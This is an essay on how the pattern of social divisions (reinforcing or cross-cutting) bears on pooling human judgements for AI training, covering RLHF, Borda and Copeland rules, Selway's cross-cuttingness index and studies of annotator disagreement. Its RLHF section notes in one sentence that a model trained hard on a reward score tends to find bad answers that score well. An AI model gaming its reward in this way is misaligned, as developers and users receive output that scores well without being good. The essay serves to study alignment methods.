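# How the structure of social divisions should shape the aggregation of human values for AI

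## Social divisions and the pooling of human preferences for AI

Companies that build AI assistants use the judgements of many people to decide how their models should answer. Those people disagree about tone, religion, politics and how far an assistant should help someone take a risk. Every developer therefore needs an aggregation rule, a procedure such as majority voting or averaging that turns many people's judgements into one result. Political scientists have long argued that the effects of majority rule on a society depend on how its divisions overlap, and in particular on whether the same people keep ending up on opposite sides. This raises the question of whether the pattern of people's disagreements should also determine how AI developers pool those people's values.

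Suppose ten people split six to four on each of five questions about an AI assistant: whether it should swear if the user does, give an opinion on abortion, discourage a legal but dangerous hobby, treat scripture as an authority when a believer asks for advice, and tell a user bluntly that their novel is bad. The assistant follows the majority each time, so four people lose on each question, for twenty losses in total. If the same four people are always in the minority, each of them loses five times and the other six never lose. If the minority changes from question to question, everyone can lose exactly twice. Someone who looked at each question separately would see no difference between the two cases.

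### Reinforcing and cross-cutting divisions

A cleavage is a lasting line of division in a population, such as class, religion, language or party. Bartolini (2011), in *Cleavages, social and political*, requires a close connection between people's social position, their beliefs and their behaviour. Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How Does the Education Cleavage Stack Up Against the Classic Cleavages*, treat it as a matter of degree, measured by how far a group with a shared social characteristic is over-represented in a political party. In 1967, Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan drew up the classic list of four cleavages for Western Europe: centre against periphery, state against church, owners against workers, and land against industry. A disagreement over whether a chatbot should swear isn't a cleavage on either definition, though people may well divide over it along the lines of an existing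 one.

Two cleavages are reinforcing when they coincide, so that knowing someone's side on one tells you their side on the other. They are cross-cutting when they are statistically independent, so that opponents on one are often allies on the other. If a country has two ethnic groups, one all rich and the other all poor, ethnicity and class reinforce each other completely. If both groups have the same proportions of rich and poor, ethnicity and class are cross-cutting.

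The political scientist Nicholas Miller illustrated the contrast in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) with two electorates voting on two proposals, X and Y. The percentages below follow the figure as corrected in 1984.

| | Reinforcing | Cross-cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Support both X and Y | 55 | 35 |
| Support X only | 5 | 25 |
| Support Y only | 5 | 25 |
| Oppose both | 35 | 15 |

Each proposal passes by 60 to 40 in both electorates, but 35 percent of the first electorate lose both votes, compared with 15 percent of the second. If the two votes were exactly independent, 16 percent would lose both (0.4 × 0.4), so Miller's second column is very close to independence. Independence is a weaker condition than the rotation among the ten people above, because with five independent questions at 60 to 40, about one person in a hundred would still lose all five by chance. Most real populations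 fall between the two columns. *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (Selway, 2011) provides a cross-cuttingness index for placing them, which runs from 0 (divisions coincide) to 1 (divisions are independent).

Miller later defined the extreme case precisely in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992). A permanent loser is a voter who belongs to no winning majority on any pair of alternatives, and a permanent winner belongs to the winning majority on every pair. If a group splits into two camps of unequal size with directly opposed rankings, everyone in the larger camp is a permanent winner and everyone in the smaller one is a permanent loser. This follows from the preferences alone, even if everyone has an equal vote and nobody cheats. The term "persistent minority" is somewhat broader and covers people who lose on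 most or all matters.

### Where the idea came from

James Madison worried about this kind of majority in *The Federalist 10*, a November 1787 essay defending the proposed American constitution. He used "faction" to mean any group of citizens whose shared passion or interest runs against other people's rights or the common good. The rest of the country can outvote a minority faction, but a majority faction can sacrifice everyone else while following the voting rules. Madison saw no acceptable way to remove the causes of faction, since that would mean either destroying liberty or giving everyone the same opinions, so he looked for a way to control its effects. He proposed a larger republic: "Extend the sphere, and you take in a greater variety of parties and interests." When there are more interests, a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression. If it does share one, its members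 will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together.

Madison's argument in this essay depends on the number of groups and doesn't need anyone to belong to more than one, though later writers often trace the idea of cross-cutting cleavages back to it. The German sociologist Georg Simmel added the idea of overlapping membership in 1908, in a chapter on the crossing of social circles, known in English as *The Web of Group-Affiliations*. A modern person belongs to a family, a trade, a church and perhaps a club, and few other people share the same combination. Lewis Coser, who built on Simmel in the 1950s, argued that people who take part in many conflicts put only part of themselves into each, so the conflicts balance one another. The passage is reproduced by RESDAL, a Latin American defence research network.

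American political scientists took up the idea after the Second World War, when many of them were trying to understand the collapse of the Weimar Republic. David Truman's *The Governmental Process* (1951) presented politics as the interaction of many interest groups with overlapping members. Lipset's *Political Man* (1960) made the best-known version of the claim, that someone whose groups all lean the same way politically is less likely to tolerate other opinions, while people whose loyalties conflict "have an interest in reducing the intensity of political conflict". Robert Dahl emphasized access to power, arguing that conflict is more likely to stay moderate where no ethnic, religious or regional subculture is indefinitely excluded from government.

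These arguments all conclude that overlapping memberships moderate conflict, but they rely on two different mechanisms, which Gordon, Landa and Le Bihan (2015) separate in *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflict*. The sociological mechanism is that people with mixed ties hear more sides and sympathise with more of them. The political mechanism concerns who gets into the winning coalition. Gordon and colleagues illustrate it with three equal factions and two yes-or-no issues, which they draw as the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If faction A sits at one corner and B and C share the diagonally opposite corner, B and C ally and set policy at their corner, √2 (about 1.41) away from A. If C instead has a corner to itself, it agrees with A on one issue and with B on the other, so it can ally with either. Policy then lands midway between C and its partner, only about 1.12 away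 from the faction left out, which also has a realistic chance of being C's partner next time.

Gordon and colleagues list several theoretical objections to the claim. A majority coalition can keep excluding the same minority even when cleavages cross-cut, because nothing forces C to switch partners. The issues may also differ in importance, and a minority that wins only on trivial ones gains little. Earlier writers disagree on this last point. Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle wrote in 1972 that a second division can help only if it matters politically, while Dahl had argued in 1966 that conciliation requires people to feel some cleavages less strongly than others. Both conditions could hold if the second division matters but less than the first, though Rabushka and Shepsle's condition favors a stronger second division and Dahl's a weaker one. Both imply that counting who sides with whom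 misses how much each division matters.

The distinction between the mechanisms matters a good deal for AI because the people whose judgements train a model mostly never meet. They don't argue, form coalitions or trade a concession on one question for support on another, so we have little reason to expect the sociological mechanism to work among them. The arithmetic of who loses and how often does carry over from politics.

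### How human judgements enter a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. The developer has the model write two answers to the same prompt and asks a person, usually a paid rater, which is better. Raters make many thousands of these comparisons.

The developer then fits a reward model to their choices. This is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score $r$. The usual fit assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

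$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap brings the probability closer to 1. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 60 percent of raters choose $A$, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because a model trained hard to raise its score tends to find bad answers that score well. In some of the many variants, developers train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, or have AI models do part of the rating.

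In the basic method, the score $r$ depends on the prompt and the answer but not on who made the choice. So the two populations of ten people, which both split six to four on every question, would produce the same scores and the same assistant, although in one of them the same four people lose every time. A developer could tell the populations apart by recording which rater made each choice, provided each rater had judged enough questions.

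Developers also write principles for their models to follow, and some consult the public about them. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Because each participant votes on many proposals, this kind of consultation does show which participants tend to agree with each other. The organisers still have to choose a rule for turning the votes into a list of principles.

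### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the project of designing AI to serve people whose values differ, instead of treating their differences as noise. In an influential formulation of the idea, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) criticize RLHF for fitting models to an "average" human preference. They define three ways a model could avoid this, and a question about assisted dying can illustrate each.

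An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time.) An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If a user asked about assisted dying, the model would present the argument for it from personal autonomy, the argument against it from the sanctity of life, and the worry about pressure on disabled people. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance.

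A steerable model can, on request, answer faithfully from a particular perspective, such as that of a Catholic or a utilitarian. If social divisions reinforce one another, a single label predicts much about a person's other views, but if they cross-cut, knowing that someone is Catholic reveals little about their views on taxes or swearing. A model that fills in those views anyway will produce a stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest that some evaluations may need to consider attributes in combination.

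A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60 percent of that population favour legal assisted dying, the model expresses that view 60 percent of the time. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this requires choosing a population, and that the model would often express a harmful opinion if it were common. They also define the match one prompt at a time, which creates another problem. A model that drew its answer to each of the five opening questions separately, at 60 to 40, would match both populations of ten perfectly. But the population with two fixed camps has only two sets of answers, and the model would produce one of them about 9 percent of the time. The rest of the time it would express a combination of views that nobody in that population holds.

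### Legitimate, brittle and exclusionary results

A pooled result is legitimate if the people it goes against still have good reason to accept it, even if they dislike it. Someone who loses two votes out of five, under a rule that gave everyone the same chance, has such a reason, but someone who loses all five may not.

A rule is exclusionary if it repeatedly leaves out the same people's views. Majority voting among the ten people with two fixed camps is the obvious example, but a rule can exclude people even if they are never outvoted. Consensus-seeking aggregation selects what people on different sides all accept and drops what divides them. With two fixed camps, it would drop all five questions, and the four people in the smaller camp might well prefer that to five defeats. But if they also want the assistant to work in their own language, and the other six would rather the developer spent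 the money elsewhere, the rule drops that proposal too, and the four are left without an assistant that works in their language.

A result is brittle if a small change in who is asked, how they are grouped or what is salient would overturn it. An exclusionary result needn't be brittle. With two solid camps of six and four, for example, the developer gets the same five answers however it sorts the people. Where divisions cross-cut, the developer has no obvious camps to start from, and the set of answers that finds support on both sides may depend on whether it sorts people by age or by religion. Miller's 1983 article is about a related tension. Pluralists such as Dahl thought certain patterns of preference were good for the stability of democracies, but according to the mathematical theory of voting, these are essentially the patterns in which majority rule fails to produce a stable choice.

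## Measuring the structure of disagreement in human feedback

Placing a real population between Miller's two columns requires a measure that distinguishes them and data detailed enough to calculate it. Political scientists have such measures, but AI developers often lack the data because the usual way of collecting human feedback discards information about who agrees with whom.

### Selway's cross-cuttingness index

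Selway introduces the index with two invented societies, Jupiter and Saturn. Each is half Blue and half Green by ethnicity, and half Alpha and half Beta by religion. On Jupiter, both ethnic groups split evenly between the religions. On Saturn, all the Blues are Alpha and all the Greens are Beta.

The calculation starts from a cross-table, which counts the people in every combination of groups. Suppose each society has 1,000 inhabitants.

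| | Jupiter | Saturn | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Alpha | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Blue and Beta | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Green and Alpha | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Green and Beta | 250 | 500 | 250 |

The last column gives the expected counts, the counts if ethnicity and religion were unrelated. Each is the product of the two groups' population shares and the total, here 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 250.

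The chi-square statistic (χ²) then measures how far the actual table departs from the expected one. To compute it, we square the difference between each cell's actual and expected counts, divide by the expected count, and add up the results. On Jupiter every difference is zero, so chi-square is 0. On Saturn every cell is off by 250 and contributes 250²/250 = 250, so chi-square is 1,000.

Chi-square grows with the number of people and categories, so a second statistic, Cramér's V, rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Selway subtracts V from 1 so that a higher number means more cross-cutting:

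$$\text{index} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,m}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, and $m$ is one less than the number of groups in the cleavage with fewer groups. Jupiter scores 1 − √(0/1,000) = 1 and Saturn scores 1 − √(1,000/1,000) = 0. The same calculation gives about 0.21 for Miller's reinforcing electorate and 0.96 for the cross-cutting one.

Selway's real-world example is Switzerland, where a 1996 survey recorded the home language and religion of 1,088 people. German and French speakers include plenty of both Protestants and Catholics. But of the 188 Italian speakers, 185 are Catholic and only one is Protestant. If language and religion were independent, about 76 would be Protestant. Chi-square is 381.2 and $m$ is 4, which gives an index of 0.704.

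That number is sensitive to very small categories. Three cells of the Swiss table, for Hindus, Muslims and Orthodox Christians whose language falls under "other", contain seven people in total and contribute about 44 percent of chi-square. If we keep only the three main languages and the two large churches, 1,027 people remain and the index drops to about 0.57 because $m$ is now 1 instead of 4, even though nobody's language or religion has changed. A team that sorts annotators into dozens of small ethnic or religious categories would face the same problem.

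The index also assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one group on each cleavage, that all groups on a cleavage are equally far apart, and that every cleavage matters equally. Dahl differed from Rabushka and Shepsle on the last point. The index handles only two cleavages at a time, and a high score can simply mean that one of them barely exists. In Selway's data, Latin America has the highest average score for ethnicity and religion, which Selway attributes to the dominance of Catholicism there.

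### Counting subgroups and counting pairs

Before Selway, researchers mostly measured social diversity with fractionalization, the probability that two people picked at random belong to different groups. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of each group's share of the population. One could try to capture two cleavages at once by applying this formula to the combined subgroups, such as Blue Alphas. Jupiter, which has four subgroups of 25 percent, would then score 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75, while Saturn, which has two subgroups of 50 percent, would score 1 − 2 × 0.5² = 0.5.

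Researchers commonly take a higher score to mean more potential for conflict, which would make Jupiter the more dangerous planet. Selway then converts all of Saturn's Blues to the Beta religion. Everyone on Saturn now shares a religion, but the score is still 0.5 because there are still two subgroups of equal size. A developer that reports how many demographic combinations its annotators cover is making the same kind of count, which shows equally little about whether the divisions coincide.

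Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed a better measure in 1970, the fraction of all pairs of people who belong to the same group on one cleavage and to different groups on the other. On Jupiter, a quarter of pairs share an ethnicity but not a religion and another quarter share a religion but not an ethnicity, so the measure is 0.5. On Saturn, no pair shares one without the other, so the measure is 0.

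The two measures agree about Saturn, but they diverge at higher values because Rae and Taylor's measure also depends on the sizes of the groups. If two independent divisions each split the population 90 to 10, Selway's index is 1 but Rae and Taylor's measure is only about 0.30, because in most pairs, both people belong to the majority on both divisions. Across the countries in Selway's data, the correlation between the two measures for language and religion is just 0.32.

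Which measure to use depends on the mechanism of interest. Rae and Taylor's measure suits the sociological mechanism because it counts pairs of people who are partly on the same side. Most annotators never meet, so it is more useful to know whether a person's position on one matter predicts their position on another, which Selway's index measures.

### Memberships and opinions

Selway cross-tabulates group memberships, such as language and religion. An analyst can run the same calculation on memberships and opinions, to find out whether men and women judge a chatbot's answers differently, for example, or on opinions about different issues. Correlation between people's opinions on different issues is called issue alignment. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of how physicists and social scientists model public opinion, lists alignment separately from polarization.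 A population can be sharply polarized on two issues even if people's opinions on one are unrelated to their opinions on the other.

These tables can lead to different conclusions about the same people. Take the ten people from the opening example, with the same four always in the minority. Half of each camp might be women, and half might be religious. Each person's answer to one question would still perfectly predict all their others, but neither gender nor religion would help predict any of them. An analyst who looked only at demographics would therefore miss the two camps.

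The table of opinions against opinions is therefore the one that matters most for counting repeated losses, but the analyst has to look at its cells as well as the index. Cramér's V has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the people who win one vote tend to win or lose the other. Suppose 60 percent of an electorate supports proposal X and 60 percent supports Y, with 20 percent supporting both, 40 percent supporting only X, 40 percent supporting only Y, and nobody opposing both. The index is 0.33, much closer to Saturn than to Jupiter, yet nobody loses both votes. In Miller's reinforcing electorate, with an index of 0.21, 35 percent of people lose both.

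In real populations, demographics are a poor substitute for people's opinions, though a tempting one because developers can ask for someone's age and politics in a minute, while finding out their opinions takes many questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares answers from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, with answers from language models playing the respondents. Among the real people, political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks. Among the simulated people, political views appear to explain 60 to 69 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and up to 67 percent for confidence in banks.

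The real figures mean that around nine-tenths of the variation in gender-role attitudes lies between people with the same political views. Judging by the simulated figures, a developer that uses AI models in place of human raters would probably measure a society much more like Saturn than the one its users live in.

### What one answer per person conceals

A cross-table of opinions needs at least two answers from each person. With one answer each, the analyst gets only the row and column totals. If a pollster asked half the voters in one of Miller's electorates about X and the other half about Y, the pollster couldn't tell which electorate it was.

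Much AI feedback is like that poll. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys two sets of proofs, one by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Luise Ge and colleagues. Both show that if each annotator makes a single comparison, a population indifferent between two answers looks the same as one evenly split into two camps with strong and opposite preferences. In both cases, half the annotators choose each answer.

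An even split in a poll can hide opposing majorities within groups. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49 percent favoured keeping special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48 percent favoured equal treatment. The national figures alone are compatible with widespread indifference, but 73 percent of the Malay respondents supported the privileges, and 65 percent of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment.

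In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half, so their averages are equal. A developer who wants to avoid leaving half the users badly served would choose the first, but single comparisons don't provide enough information to identify it.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out exactly what is missing. In their model, a list of numbers $\phi$ describes the features of each possible answer, and a list of weights $\theta$ describes how much a person likes or dislikes each feature. The answer's value to that person is the weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi$, and they choose answer 1 over answer 2 if

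$$\theta \cdot (\phi_1 - \phi_2) \geq 0.$$

If half the population is at some $\theta$ and the other half is at its opposite, $-\theta$, each camp picks the answer the other rejects, so every comparison splits 50 to 50. This is true for any $\theta$, so the developer would receive the same data whether the camps disagreed over religion or over swearing.

In this model, developers can learn the average $\theta$ from a single comparison per person, and that average is enough to find the answer with the highest average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that developers can't learn the average reward from anonymous preferences, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues give every person's $\theta$ the same length, so no one has stronger preferences overall than anyone else, and they allow the developer to ask questions in every direction.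 If some people care much more than others, developers can't tell how much more from a vote count.

With two comparisons per person, the developer can calculate $Q_2(q_1, q_2)$, the share of people who choose the first answer in both. Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the differences in features between the two answers in each comparison. This share is one cell of the cross-table, and together with the totals it fixes the other three. Averaging over many randomly chosen pairs of questions gives

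$$M_2 = \frac{1}{c_d^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_2(q_1, q_2)\, q_1 q_2^{\top}\right],$$

where $c_d$ is a constant that depends only on the number of features. $M_2$ is a table of the average products of people's weights. Once the averages have been taken into account, it shows whether people who favour one feature also tend to favour another, which is the model's version of issue alignment.

Ge and colleagues also prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of $\theta$, however many camps it contains. One comparison per person determines the odd-numbered moments of the distribution (the mean is the first). The even-numbered moments can be built from products of two odd-degree terms, which come from the same person's answers to two questions.

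The conditions are demanding, since people's values have to be weighted sums of known features and the developer must be able to produce a pair of answers that differ in any chosen direction. "Identify" also means with unlimited data, and with only two comparisons per person, recovering the finer details takes more people than recovering $M_2$. Asking a richer question can avoid some of this effort. In the same model, one comparison per person is enough if people report only strong preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Chidambaram and colleagues as arguing for three-way answers instead of two-way ones.

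Measuring the structure of disagreement depends on knowing which answers came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically collect preference datasets without retaining annotator identifiers. Without identifiers, a developer can't link any two comparisons to the same annotator, even if that annotator made a thousand of them.

### Group differences in real feedback

The most detailed evidence on demographic groups comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five AI answers to prompts about gender. They rated each answer on five scales: toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. An unfiltered model wrote the answers so that some would be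 objectionable.

The researchers then estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic and 20.9 percent less biased than women did. Conservatives rated them 27.9 percent more sensitive and 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. Black participants rated them 58 percent more sensitive and 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6 percent less helpful than younger people did. These percentages come from a model of the odds of giving a higher rating, so they aren't differences in points on the scale or in shares of people.

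No single demographic division appeared on all five scales. Ratings differed by gender on toxicity and bias, by age only on helpfulness, and by politics and ethnicity on sensitivity and emotional awareness. Conservatives and Black participants also differed from the comparison groups in the same direction, although Black Americans vote heavily Democratic. This is roughly the pattern that cross-cutting divisions would produce. The evidence is limited, though, because the five scales rate the same answers rather than separate issues like abortion and swearing, and all the prompts were about gender.

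The differences carried over into models when Ali and colleagues trained separate ones on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' instead of conservatives' ratings, or on White instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by nearly 5 points. Models trained on different groups' toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness, nor did those trained on different groups' emotional awareness ratings differ significantly in toxicity.

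*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) finds that a different division, age, is the largest. It ranks AI models by how much people like them and compares the rankings across groups. A model's position shifts by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model from the French company Mistral ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. Overall liking is probably closer to helpfulness than to toxicity, so this result fits with Ali and colleagues' finding that age matters for helpfulness. Neither result resembles the classic list of cleavages, which doesn't include age.

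Ali and colleagues' figures on agreement within groups help show how much of the disagreement the groups account for, which differences between group averages don't show. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity, alpha was 0.44 among Black participants, 0.39 among liberals, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.35 among White participants and 0.33 among conservatives. If any of these groups had a settled common view, its alpha would be close to 1. Conservatives disagreed with one another about 67 percent as much as they would by chance.

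So most of the disagreement about toxicity is within the groups, at least when the analyst groups raters by one characteristic at a time. Combining characteristics might explain more, but with about three raters per answer, each combination has little data. The paper's headline figure, that participants disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases, is less informative because it counts any difference on a five-point scale, and two people choosing points at random would differ 80 percent of the time.

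In Malaysia, Chua and colleagues showed 20 people from several ethnic groups AI-written answers to 107 prompts on contested local subjects and asked which were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers, and the three people who judged it could accept any number of them. On 79 percent of prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support. Chua and colleagues conclude that picking one winner discards answers that most people accept.

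That conclusion holds, but the figure isn't evidence of structured disagreement. Participants accepted 65 percent of the answers they saw. If each had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers, which is almost exactly the observed number. Participants' written reasons are better evidence. Some, for instance, accepted a discarded answer on the use of Malay in private companies because it explained the tension between national identity and workplace habits. Chua and colleagues didn't use ethnicity to predict anyone's answers, and 20 people would almost certainly have been too few for that.

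Neither study provides a table showing how people's opinions on one item relate to their opinions on another. In Ali and colleagues' data, each person judged five of 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs. For two of those pairs chosen at random, the chance that even one participant judged both is less than one in 140.

Some datasets are more promising because they record who gave each judgement. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries. DICES, from Lora Aroyo and colleagues in 2023, treats disagreement about the safety of chatbot conversations as information. Information is also lost when both answers on offer take the same side, because annotators who disagree about the issue cannot show it. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces, addresses this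 problem. Its creators compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries and, as Ali and colleagues report, found much less variation among the models than among the people.

No published study seems to have calculated Selway's index, or any similar measure of cross-cuttingness, on human feedback data. We know that demographic groups differ on average and that people within them disagree a good deal, but not whether the annotators outvoted on one prompt are mostly the same people outvoted on others.

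### Whether the answers are stable preferences

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that before measuring the structure of disagreement, developers should check whether annotators have preferences about the things they are judging. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

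Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, by finding pairs of very similar items scored by the same annotator. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. About 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One PRISM annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor that meant much the same thing in different words.

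Some of these inconsistencies may not matter. A 15-point shift needn't change which of two answers a person would choose. The PluriHarms analysis also rests on only seven pairs of prompts. But removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Removing the less consistent annotators wasn't neutral either, because they rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency is biased and doesn't average out. Part of the link could come from the rating scale itself, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer who drops inconsistent annotators to reduce noise may also drop the more permissive ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so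 the developer couldn't use them to screen for it in advance.

Noise of this kind makes divisions look more cross-cutting than they are. Suppose a population splits like Saturn over two questions, but each person gives the opposite of their real view 20 percent of the time. The index comes out at 0.64 instead of 0, so a society of two fixed camps looks fairly mixed. Small samples make divisions look less cross-cutting. If two evenly split opinions are independent but only 25 people have answered both questions, the index averages about 0.84 instead of 1.

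Asking some people the same question twice would help to separate noise from lasting disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an anonymous 50–50 split could come from two fixed camps, from people who answer at random, or from people who have no preference but must choose. They define persistent disagreement, $\tau$, as the variation between people in their average answers, with the two possible answers coded as +1 and −1. It equals twice the gap between two rates:

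$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

$D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different people disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the noisy version of Saturn, these rates are 50 percent and 32 percent, so $\tau$ is 0.36. The correlation between answers to the two different questions is also 0.36. Since answers to one question predict answers to the other as well as they predict repeated answers to the same question, the analyst can conclude that both questions divide people along the same line and that noise produced the apparent mixing.

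Saravanan and colleagues add that a "no preference" option would show how many people took a side only because they were forced to choose. They have tested the method only on synthetic data, and it assumes that people's first answers don't influence their second. Annotators who remember what they said will seem more settled than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that two people may consistently mean different things by a word like "helpful". One may want information and the other emotional support. Repeating the question can't detect this, because each person will answer the same way every time.

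## How averaging and majority voting distribute wins and losses

A developer needs several judgments from each person to separate lasting disagreement from noise, but standard reward learning uses only the share of people who prefer each answer to each alternative. To find out who wins and who loses, we need to know how the method turns those shares into a ranking and how the same people fare from one prompt to the next.

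### How reward learning ranks answers

Halpern and colleagues describe an idealised case with one prompt, unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. In that case, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[P(y \succ z)\right]$$

Here $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages over the pool of answers the developer uses for comparisons. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who advocated the equivalent voting rule in eighteenth-century France. In that rule, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each candidate one point for every rival ranked lower.

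The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change to the score $r(y)$ can't make people's choices any more probable, so the slope of the fit with respect to $r(y)$ is zero. That slope is proportional to the gap between how often $y$ actually wins its comparisons and how often the model predicts it will win. The two must therefore be equal:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}\right]$$

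The right-hand side is the same function of $r(y)$ for every answer, and it always increases with $r(y)$. So the answer with the higher Borda score also has the higher reward.

*The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* (Mackie, 2006) gives an example that shows what kind of answer this favours. Of 100 voters, 40 rank three options A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. Suppose the options are answers to a question about assisted dying, where A argues for it, C argues against it and B sets out both sides. Only 25 voters put B first, but B beats a random alternative 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent for C and 40 percent for A. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring the compromise that no group strongly objects to, while its critics complain that it favours blandness.

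The compromise wins here because of the 25 people in the middle. If 60 percent of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them C, B, A, then A scores 60 percent, B 50 and C 40. Whenever two camps have exactly opposite rankings, the Borda ranking matches the larger camp's, however many answers there are, because that camp wins every pairwise comparison by the same margin. Borda can help a minority only if the majority is divided or shares some of the minority's preferences.

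Before fitting a reward model, many developers replace people's individual choices on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. Reward learning then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. This can produce a different ranking from Borda's rule, which uses each answer's average win rate. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B, and the developer adds C, a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with either. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 70 percent. Adding C therefore moves B ahead of A under Borda, while A still wins under Copeland because a majority prefers it to both B and C.

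A Borda result can change depending on which answers the developer happens to sample. Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways, which makes the problem worse. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, though someone then has to decide what counts as resemblance.

Real reward models also depart from the ideal case by computing every score with one shared set of parameters, so adjusting one answer's score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem, proved by Luise Ge and others in 2024, showing that such a model can rank answer A below answer B even though every annotator prefers A. This happens when other comparisons matter more to the overall fit. Nothing in the fit compensates people who have already lost on other prompts.

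The last training step enlarges whatever advantage an answer has. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{k\,r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The weaker the penalty for drifting from the original model, the larger $k$ is. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two answers and 60 percent of people prefer the first. The trained model writes the first answer 60 percent of the time if $k$ is 1, 88 percent if $k$ is 5, and 98 percent if $k$ is 10. Training on averaged preferences with a weak penalty therefore produces something very close to majority rule.

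### Adding up wins and losses

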